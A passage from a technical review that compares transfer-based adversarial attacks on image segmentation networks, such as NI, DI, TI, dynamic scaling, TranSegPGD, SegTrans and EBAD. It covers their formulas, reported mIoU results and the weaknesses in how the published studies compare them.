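4. Run the surrogate on the result and add up the cross-entropy over all pixels.
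5. Compute the gradient with respect to $x^{nes}$, going back through the padding and resizing.
6. Smooth that gradient with the kernel $W$ (TI).
7. Divide it by the sum of its absolute values and add $\mu g^t$ to get $g^{t+1}$ (NI).
8. Move each value of $x^t$ by $\alpha$ in the direction of the sign of $g^{t+1}$, and project the result back into the budget.

The last step starts from $x^t$ and discards the look-ahead image. Each iteration still needs only one forward and one backward pass.

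Step 4 needs care because resizing moves the objects in the image but doesn't change the label map. If the attack enlarges an image from 500 to 550 pixels a side, then adds 4 columns on the left and 6 rows at the top, the pixel at column 100, row 200 moves to column 114, row 226. Comparing the new prediction with the old label map would match many pixels to labels for other parts of the scene.

There are two standard remedies. The attacker can resize and pad the label map in the same way as the image, copying the nearest label because averaging class numbers would be meaningless, and leave the padding out of the loss. Or the attacker can crop the padding from the network's logits, resize them to the original grid and compare them with the unchanged labels. He and colleagues leave $y$ unchanged in their formula, which would fit the second method, but they do not explain how they handle the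 alignment.

### Results on convolutional networks

He et al. ran every iterative attack for 10 iterations with a budget of 8/255. The table gives the target's mIoU after the attack, in percent. On clean images, the PASCAL VOC targets score about 65% to 78% and the Cityscapes targets about 73% to 78%. "R50", "R101" and "MobileNet" are DeepLab networks with those backbones.

| Source → target | PGD | DI | TI | NI | All three |
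| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **PASCAL VOC** | | | | | |
| R50 → R101 | 42.3 | 29.3 | 38.7 | 26.1 | 20.1 |
| R50 → FCN | 56.8 | 50.4 | 51.9 | 42.5 | 31.0 |
| R101 → R50 | 35.6 | 25.5 | 35.4 | 22.4 | 19.2 |
| R101 → FCN | 56.7 | 50.3 | 52.4 | 43.4 | 32.6 |
| FCN → R50 | 19.9 | 17.5 | 22.7 | 16.1 | 16.2 |
| FCN → R101 | 29.8 | 25.4 | 32.6 | 22.3 | 22.5 |
| **Cityscapes** | | | | | |
| R50 → R101 | 29.9 | 19.3 | 25.6 | 14.0 | 8.9 |
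| R50 → MobileNet | 39.9 | 25.8 | 32.3 | 17.5 | 7.9 |
| R101 → R50 | 20.6 | 15.4 | 19.8 | 11.0 | 11.5 |
| R101 → MobileNet | 38.8 | 26.8 | 32.7 | 16.7 | 10.5 |
| MobileNet → R50 | 47.4 | 34.0 | 38.9 | 29.8 | 12.9 |
| MobileNet → R101 | 54.5 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 34.6 | 20.0 |

NI is the strongest single technique in every row. On average it lowers mIoU by 14.7 points more than PGD does, compared with 9.1 for DI and 3.4 for TI. The combination lowers it by a further 6.9 points. It beats NI in nine of the twelve rows, by between 3 and 17 points, and loses by less than half a point in the other three. Its perturbations change the image about as much as NI's, so this extra gain does not come from using more of the budget. (The paper's success rates for the combination on FCN imply an mIoU of about 35% and 33%, instead of 31.0% and 32.6%. Both versions are well below NI's.)

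### Whether the parts complement each other

These results show that adding DI and TI together often improves on NI alone. They do not show that both are necessary, because He and colleagues did not test any two of the techniques without the third. On its own, DI performs much better than TI, so NI with DI might match or beat all three combined. With FCN as the surrogate, DI alone improves on PGD, TI alone does worse than PGD, and combining all three does not improve on NI. TI may be cancelling DI's contribution there, but confirming this would require testing NI and DI without TI.

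Xie and colleagues tested momentum and DI on image classifiers. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the average success rate on three other normally trained networks was 11.8% with neither technique, 28.2% with DI alone, 32.9% with momentum alone and 57.1% with both. The joint gain of 45.3 points exceeds the sum of the separate gains, 37.6 points. One plausible reason is that each random resize gives a noisy gradient, and momentum averages these gradients over iterations.

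Later work on segmentation supports momentum more than it supports the full combination. Park, Park and Shin (2025), in *FSPGD*, tested each technique alone with 20 iterations at 8/255. Across their 38 pairs of source and target, NI transferred better than PGD in 32, DI in 19 and TI in only 8. DI helped in all 12 pairs on PASCAL VOC but in only 7 of 26 on Cityscapes, where He and colleagues had found it always helped. The two studies used different networks and iteration counts, and perhaps different kernels and label handling, so the reason for the disagreement is unclear.

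In *SegTrans* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), ordinary momentum lowered mIoU by an average of 41.8 points over twelve transfer settings, compared with 29.8 for PGD, and ran at about the same speed. Momentum again changed the image more. Neither study tested NI, DI and TI together, and as of October 2026 no later study seems to have repeated the combined experiment on segmentation. Wang and colleagues also excluded combinations of different kinds of technique from their classification benchmark.

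### Vision foundation models

He and colleagues also tried the attack on Segment Anything (SAM), a large promptable transformer-based segmenter. They computed perturbations on its smallest version, ViT-B, with a budget of 12/255 and 16 iterations, and applied them to ViT-L and ViT-H, which have about four and seven times as many parameters. Both NI and the combination transferred, but NI alone transferred better. They support these results with example masks but no scores. They suspect that the techniques suit convolutional networks better than transformers.

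The results of Park and colleagues fit that suspicion. These are the mIoU scores that remain on Cityscapes with transformer-based surrogates.

| Source → target | PGD | DI | TI | NI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SegFormer → Mask2Former | 48.4 | 46.8 | 55.6 | 43.8 |
| Mask2Former → SegFormer | 49.3 | 50.9 | 59.7 | 45.9 |
| SegFormer → PSPNet-R50 | 29.9 | 41.9 | 50.6 | 30.3 |
| Mask2Former → PSPNet-R50 | 39.4 | 50.3 | 56.8 | 42.8 |

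NI improves transfer between the two transformers, DI makes little difference and TI makes transfer considerably worse. If SAM behaves similarly, adding DI and TI to NI would weaken the attack, which is what He and colleagues observed. Against the convolutional PSPNet, none of the techniques beats plain PGD.

Newer attacks on SAM use other methods, so they do not resolve this question. *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models* (2024) also computes perturbations on ViT-B and reports transfer to several variants, including the lightweight EfficientSAM. *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (2026) tests transfer from SAM3 to its close successor SAM3.1.

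### Merging compared with selecting

The composed attack applies TI at every iteration to every image, whether or not it helps, and produces only one perturbation per image. An attack ensemble could instead run NI with and without TI as separate attacks and keep the more damaging result for each image.

Selecting a combination by testing NI with and without each of the other two techniques takes four runs, or 40 gradient computations per image instead of 10. It also requires feedback from the target or, if the attacker relies purely on transfer, from a similar stand-in model.

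An evaluator who has the target's weights can choose freely among these techniques but has less use for them. When the same DeepLabv3 network was both source and target on PASCAL VOC, the combination reduced mIoU to 8.3%, compared with 8.6% for NI and 9.4% for plain PGD.

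## Structured attacks on one surrogate compared with model ensembles

An attacker with one surrogate can also improve transfer by exploiting how segmentation networks work. Dynamic scaling varies the image size during the attack, TranSegPGD changes how much weight each pixel gets, and SegTrans hides most of the image from the surrogate at each step.

Researchers noticed early that segmentation attacks transfer poorly between networks. In *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* (2018), Xiao, Deng and colleagues computed perturbations that fooled the network they were computed for on at least 96% of pixels but transferred poorly to others. They suggested that a perturbation may concentrate on one region, while each network uses the surrounding context differently.

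### Dynamic scaling

*Adversarial Examples on Segmentation Models Can be Easy to Transfer*, by the four researchers who later published SegPGD, proposes dynamic scaling because segmentation networks differ in how they recognise objects of many sizes. Some use filters that sample widely spaced pixels, and others pool features over regions of several sizes. A perturbation that suits one network's scales may therefore not suit another's.

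A test on a single PSPNet supports this. An ordinary attack at full size left 2.2% mIoU, but when the researchers shrank the same perturbed images to half size, the network scored 64.0%. With dynamic scaling it scored 21.9%. (Shrinking also averages neighbouring pixels, which removes fine detail from the perturbation, so part of the recovery may have little to do with how the network handles scale.)

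At every iteration, the attack draws a random ratio $r$ and resizes both the image and its label map by that ratio. With $S_r$ for the resizing, it maximises

$$\frac{1}{wh}\sum_a\mathcal{L}_{CE}\big(f(S_r(x+\delta))_a,\;S_r(y)_a\big),\qquad r\sim U[1-\lambda,\,1+\lambda].$$

The main experiments use $\lambda=0.5$, so an image 512 pixels wide can be resized to any width from 256 to 768 pixels. The original DI enlarges images by only about 10%. Even $\lambda=0.1$ improved transfer considerably, and values above 0.5 made little further difference.

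The attack runs for 1,000 iterations, far more than most transfer attacks. Ordinary attacks on ResNet surrogates transferred best after about five iterations and then got worse. Those on a VGG surrogate, which has no skip connections, did not get worse even after 10,000. With random resizing, attacks on ResNet surrogates also kept improving, and 200 iterations were enough for good transfer.

On PASCAL VOC, with PSPNet-ResNet50 as the surrogate, dynamic scaling lowered the mIoU of PSPNet-ResNet101 to 16.1%, while the ordinary attack lowered it to 37.1% at its best iteration count. Against adversarially trained victim models, dynamic scaling lowered mIoU by only 0.8 to 1.9 points more than the ordinary attack. One adversarially trained PSPNet still scored at least 64.4% under attack, compared with 73.5% on clean images.

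### TranSegPGD

Jia, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *TranSegPGD*, leave the image alone and reweight its pixels. The attack begins like SegPGD, but in its second stage it measures how far the surrogate's prediction for each pixel has moved:

$$D_a=\sum_k p'_{a,k}\log\frac{p'_{a,k}}{p_{a,k}},$$

where $p_a$ and $p'_a$ are the predicted probabilities on the clean and perturbed images. Pixels with a $D_a$ above the image's average then receive more weight than the rest.

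The reasoning is that networks handle inputs far from their training data badly, so pixels that the attack has moved furthest should also fool other networks. But $D_a$ depends only on the surrogate. Suppose there are two classes and a pixel's true class starts with a probability of 0.95. $D_a$ is 2.9 if the attack lowers that probability to 0.01 and 1.0 if the attack lowers it to 0.45. The second stage therefore favours pixels that the surrogate misclassifies with high confidence, which cross-entropy already favours. That extreme confidence in the wrong class may also be peculiar to the surrogate.

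The published pseudocode also applies the first stage whenever any pixel is wrong. This is nearly always the case, so the working code presumably uses a different condition to switch between stages.

In transfers between ResNet50 and ResNet101 networks on PASCAL VOC, TranSegPGD lowered mIoU by 1.3 to 3.3 points more than PGD and 0.7 to 2.3 points more than SegPGD. All three attacks ran for 20 iterations at 8/255. Differences this small could partly reflect random starting points.

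The victims' clean scores match those in the dynamic scaling study to two decimals, so the networks are probably the same and the results can be roughly compared. When attacks were transferred from DeepLabv3-ResNet50 to PSPNet-ResNet101, the victim's score fell to 30.6% after 20 iterations of TranSegPGD, 22.0% after five iterations of an ordinary attack, and 12.3% after 1,000 iterations of dynamic scaling. Stopping early seems to have helped more than reweighting here, but with PSPNet-ResNet50 as the surrogate, ordinary attacks did equally well with five and 20 iterations.

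### SegTrans

Song and colleagues give two reasons why segmentation attacks transfer badly, and designed SegTrans to address both. First, networks can use context to correct local errors. A network that recognises a rider can use the rider to identify the bicycle underneath, even if the perturbation has damaged the bicycle's own features. Second, perturbations overfit the features one surrogate relies on, and networks with other designs attend to different parts of the same object.

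SegTrans therefore computes gradients on images that have lost most of their context:

1. Divide the image into $N$ equal cells.
2. Pick a random rectangle in each cell.
3. Set every pixel outside the rectangles to zero.
4. Run the surrogate on this masked image and compute cross-entropy against the full label map.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are $T$ masked versions, and add up their losses.
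6. Change the perturbation so as to raise that sum, keep it within the budget, and start the next iteration.

With $R_{ij}$ for the rectangle in cell $i$ of version $j$, the attack maximises

$$\sum_{j=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_{CE}\big(f((x+\delta)\odot m_j),\,y\big),\qquad m_j=\min\Big(1,\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}_{R_{ij}}\Big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The standard settings are $N=16$, $T=5$, squares of 32 pixels a side and ten iterations.

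On a 512 × 512 image, each mask keeps 6.25% of the pixels, and five masks together keep at most 31%. Hidden pixels have no gradient, so one iteration changes only the pixels that at least one mask keeps. The loss, however, covers the whole label map, including blacked-out areas that the surrogate has probably already misclassified. Under ordinary cross-entropy, these areas may dominate the gradient. The ablations do not include the obvious variation of leaving them out of the loss.

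The evidence for the two reasons is suggestive. Perturbations did more damage after Song and colleagues removed the background from the images, as the argument about context predicts, but such images are also unusual inputs for the network. Heat maps for a few images show that different networks attend to different areas and that masking makes those areas more similar. A simpler possible explanation is that random masks vary the input, much as DI does, and that adding five gradients averages out some noise.

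### Dynamic scaling against EBAD

Cai and colleagues compare EBAD with dynamic scaling on Cityscapes. The table shows the mIoU remaining after each attack, in percent. It also includes the VGG surrogate from the dynamic scaling study, which Cai and colleagues omit.

| Attack and surrogates | PSPNet-ResNet50 | DeepLabv3-ResNet50 | PSPNet-ResNet101 | DeepLabv3-ResNet101 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
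| Dynamic scaling, PSPNet-ResNet50 | 0.82 (white-box) | 1.36 | 8.04 | 9.00 |
| Dynamic scaling, DeepLabv3-ResNet50 | 1.23 | 0.61 (white-box) | 7.97 | 7.11 |
| Dynamic scaling, FCN8s-VGG16 | 3.72 | 3.83 | 7.41 | 7.75 |
| EBAD, six with ResNet50, no queries | 3.62 | 4.02 | 4.91 | 4.84 |
| EBAD, six with ResNet50, 20 queries | 0.90 | 0.94 | 1.55 | 1.09 |

Without queries, dynamic scaling does better than the ensemble on the ResNet50 victims but worse on the ResNet101 victims. With 20 queries, the ensemble beats every black-box result for dynamic scaling.

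The two lowest dynamic scaling scores are white-box results, so the fair comparison with EBAD on ResNet50 victims is with the transfer scores of 1.23% and 1.36%. These are still close to the white-box scores, so a perturbation computed on one network works almost as well on another that has a different decoder but the same backbone. The two networks probably also started training from the same ImageNet weights.

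The VGG surrogate helps show whether an attack succeeds because the backbones match or because the victim is easy to fool. VGG is not the backbone of any of the four victims, yet attacks from this surrogate leave about twice as much mIoU on the ResNet101 networks as on the ResNet50 ones, so the ResNet101 networks are somewhat harder to fool regardless of backbone match. ResNet50 surrogates do no better against them than VGG does, so sharing a backbone family seems to help little on Cityscapes.

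SegTrans depends on the backbone in much the same way. With an FCN-ResNet50 surrogate on PASCAL VOC, it reduced the mIoU of DeepLabv3+ to 2.3% with a ResNet50 backbone, 13.0% with ResNet101 and 18.4% with MobileNet. Song and colleagues' conclusion that the choice of surrogate matters little is roughly true of the decoder but not of the backbone.

However, the Cityscapes comparison has a serious problem. The dynamic scaling scores in the EBAD paper equal those in the 2021 study to two decimals, but the victim models seem to differ, since they score 77% to 79% on clean images in the EBAD paper and 63% to 65% in the earlier one. Cai and colleagues almost certainly reused the published scores instead of running the attack on their own victims. They almost certainly did the same for ordinary PGD on a single PSPNet or DeepLabv3, so comparisons between those surrogates and the ensemble have the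 same weakness.

Dividing by the clean scores does not change which attack lowers mIoU more. On ResNet101 victims, dynamic scaling from ResNet50 surrogates leaves 11% to 14% of the clean mIoU, and the six-model ensemble without queries leaves about 6%. On ResNet50 victims, the figures are about 2% and 5%. The iteration counts may explain some of the difference on ResNet50, since 1,000 iterations give the attack much more time to exploit a shared backbone.

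On PASCAL VOC, dynamic scaling was stronger than the ensemble against ResNet101 victims, the reverse of the Cityscapes result, so neither method is better on both datasets. Dynamic scaling from DeepLabv3-ResNet50 reduced the score of PSPNet-ResNet101 to 12.3% and that of DeepLabv3-ResNet101 to 13.6%. An ensemble of six ResNet50 surrogates reduced them to 24.3% and 24.6% without queries, and to 18.1% and 17.6% with 20 queries. These scores also come from two different studies, but the victims' clean scores differ by less than two points, so this comparison is more trustworthy than the Cityscapes one.

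### SegTrans against EBAD

SegTrans reportedly beats EBAD, the best earlier method in the study, by an average of 8.55 percentage points in transfer success, measured as the drop in mIoU, and is more than twice as efficient. The average covers twelve pairs of surrogate and victim. The two models in each pair have different backbones, which makes this a reasonably demanding test.

The table gives averages calculated from the published results. The third column gives the root-mean-square change in pixel values, out of 255, derived from the reported image quality. All attacks had a limit of 8. Speeds are for one pair of networks.

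| Attack | Average drop in mIoU | Size of change | Images per second, PASCAL VOC | Images per second, Cityscapes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | 29.8 | 3.3 | 2.36 | 2.86 |
| TranSegPGD | 32.4 | 3.3 | 2.27 | 2.61 |
| Dynamic scaling | 37.0 | 3.2 | 2.28 | 3.04 |
| PGD with momentum | 41.8 | 6.3 | 2.41 | 2.80 |
| EBAD | 43.0 | 3.3 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| SegTrans | 51.6 | 7.6 | 1.93 | 2.19 |

SegTrans ran 1.9 times as fast as EBAD on PASCAL VOC and 2.1 times as fast on Cityscapes, so the paper's efficiency claim is about right. It was 18% and 23% slower than PGD in the paper's own timings, although the paper claims it is at most 6% slower.

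Song and colleagues do not state how many surrogates EBAD used or whether it could query the victim. Its speed of about one second per image makes 20 queries very unlikely. Even with two surrogates, 20 queries took Cai and colleagues about 50 seconds per Cityscapes image, and a faster graphics card would hardly reduce that to one second. On PASCAL VOC, EBAD lowered the mIoU of DeepLabv3+-ResNet101 to between 26% and 32%, close to what Cai and colleagues found for small and medium ensembles without queries. The study therefore probably compares SegTrans with the weaker form of EBAD, which makes no queries.

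SegTrans also changes the image more than twice as much as EBAD does under the same limit. The comparison is legitimate because the limit allowed EBAD to make larger changes, but the step rule may account for some of SegTrans's lead. Momentum alone, on one surrogate, comes within 1.3 points of EBAD, so an ensemble with momentum might close much of the gap to SegTrans.

In other respects the comparison disadvantages SegTrans, which uses one surrogate while EBAD presumably uses several. A fair test would use the same step rule and number of gradient computations for both attacks, and report EBAD's results with and without queries.

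Dynamic scaling gets a worse deal than EBAD. Song and colleagues kept the attack settings the same for all methods, which presumably gave it ten iterations instead of 1,000. In their test it left 35.5% on DeepLabv3+-ResNet101 from an FCN surrogate, whereas the original study reported 13.6% to 23.7% on DeepLabv3-ResNet101. (Three of its twelve results also match those of another attack to two decimals, which suggests a copying error.)

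### Cost at equal success

Several attacks reach roughly the same result on PASCAL VOC against a DeepLab victim with a ResNet101 backbone, but they need very different resources. The gradient counts for EBAD are based on an assumed ten PGD steps per set of weights, as in BASES.

| Attack | Surrogates | Queries | Gradient computations per image | mIoU left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dynamic scaling | DeepLabv3-ResNet50 | 0 | 1,000 | 13.6 |
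| SegTrans | FCN-ResNet50 | 0 | 50 | 13.0 |
| EBAD | Six with ResNet50 | 20 | About 1,200 | 17.6 |
| EBAD | Six with ResNet101 | 0 | About 60 | 12.4 |

The SegTrans victim is a DeepLabv3+ and the others are DeepLabv3, so differences of a point or two mean little. SegTrans appears to need the least compute when the attacker does not know the victim's backbone. When the attacker does know it, six matching surrogates take about as little compute to run, and 20 queries lower the victim's mIoU to 3.3%.

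Gradient counts leave out the effort of obtaining the surrogates. Cai and colleagues list memory, computation and the need for a diverse set of models as limitations of their method. Public collections make such models easy to find for street scenes and everyday photographs. For a specialised medical task, an attacker may struggle to find six networks, whereas a structured attack needs only one.

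### Combining structured attacks with ensembles

Structured attacks change the image or the pixel weights, while an ensemble changes which networks contribute to the gradient, so the two are easy to combine. With $\tau_j$ for a random transformation and $\alpha_i$ for the weight of surrogate $i$, the attacker would maximise

$$\sum_i\alpha_i\sum_j\mathcal{L}_i\big(f_i(\tau_j(x+\delta)),\,\tau_j(y)\big).$$

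In dynamic scaling, $\tau_j$ resizes both the image and the labels, while in SegTrans it masks only the image. Using five masks for each of six surrogates would require 30 gradients per iteration, but drawing one new mask for each surrogate would require only six.

The two approaches could complement each other, because random resizing cannot reproduce the features of a missing backbone, and six networks that all receive the image at one size may share the same sensitivity to scale. But both may remove much the same errors, and combining them would then gain less than the sum of their separate gains.

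None of the papers on the three structured attacks reports a test with a surrogate ensemble, and Cai and colleagues use dynamic scaling only as a competing method for comparison. The closest test is by Jia and colleagues, who combined TranSegPGD with momentum on one surrogate. When attacks were transferred from PSPNet-ResNet50 to PSPNet-ResNet101 on PASCAL VOC, momentum alone lowered mIoU by 7.2 points more than PGD did, reweighting alone by 2.3 points more, and both together by 10.5 points more. The combined gain was therefore at least the sum of the separate gains, but momentum, unlike an ensemble, adds no information from other networks.

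*Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Gao, 2026) describes BMAT, a newer method that uses a second network to choose where the attack starts, without adding that network's loss to the main surrogate's. BMAT runs a short trial attack on the main surrogate while adjusting a temporary copy of the surrogate's weights to resist the perturbation. It then checks the result on the second network and moves the starting point to do more damage there. After several rounds, it restores the original weights and runs an ordinary attack from the learned starting point.

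Liu and colleagues report that this strengthens a range of existing attacks in classification and segmentation. Their comparison includes EBAD, SegPGD and CosPGD, but not dynamic scaling, TranSegPGD or SegTrans. A direct test would compare attacks using one surrogate and six, each with and without dynamic scaling, for the same number of gradient computations, on victims whose backbones differ from those of the surrogates.

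### Transformer victims

The original tests of dynamic scaling, SegTrans and EBAD on segmentation used only convolutional victims. TranSegPGD was also tested on transformers, where it was much weaker. The following are the victims' mIoU scores on PASCAL VOC after a TranSegPGD attack with momentum, using PSPNet-ResNet50 as the surrogate.

| Victim | Clean | Momentum | Momentum and TranSegPGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
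| PSPNet-ResNet101 | 79.1 | 29.7 | 26.4 |
| SegFormer | 77.2 | 43.6 | 42.6 |
| Segmenter | 78.5 | 54.5 | 53.8 |

Reweighting lowered the score by 3.3 points on the convolutional victim but by at most one point on the transformers. On Cityscapes, the combination reduced the score to 44.0% on SegFormer and 13.2% on PSPNet-ResNet101.

These scores do not show that transformers are robust. In an example from He and colleagues, white-box PGD made MaskFormer, another transformer-based segmenter, label every pixel as "towel". The difficulty is in transferring a perturbation from a convolutional surrogate to a transformer, and a transformer surrogate might do better.

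Liu and colleagues tested BMAT (August 2026) on ten victim models, including SegFormer and SETR, on both Cityscapes and ADE20K. They report that it lowers mIoU by 43.7% on Cityscapes and 46.4% on ADE20K, and that it improves transfer between different architectures. These figures combine the results for transformers and convolutional networks. As of October 2026, no published study seems to compare dynamic scaling or SegTrans with a surrogate ensemble on transformer victims.
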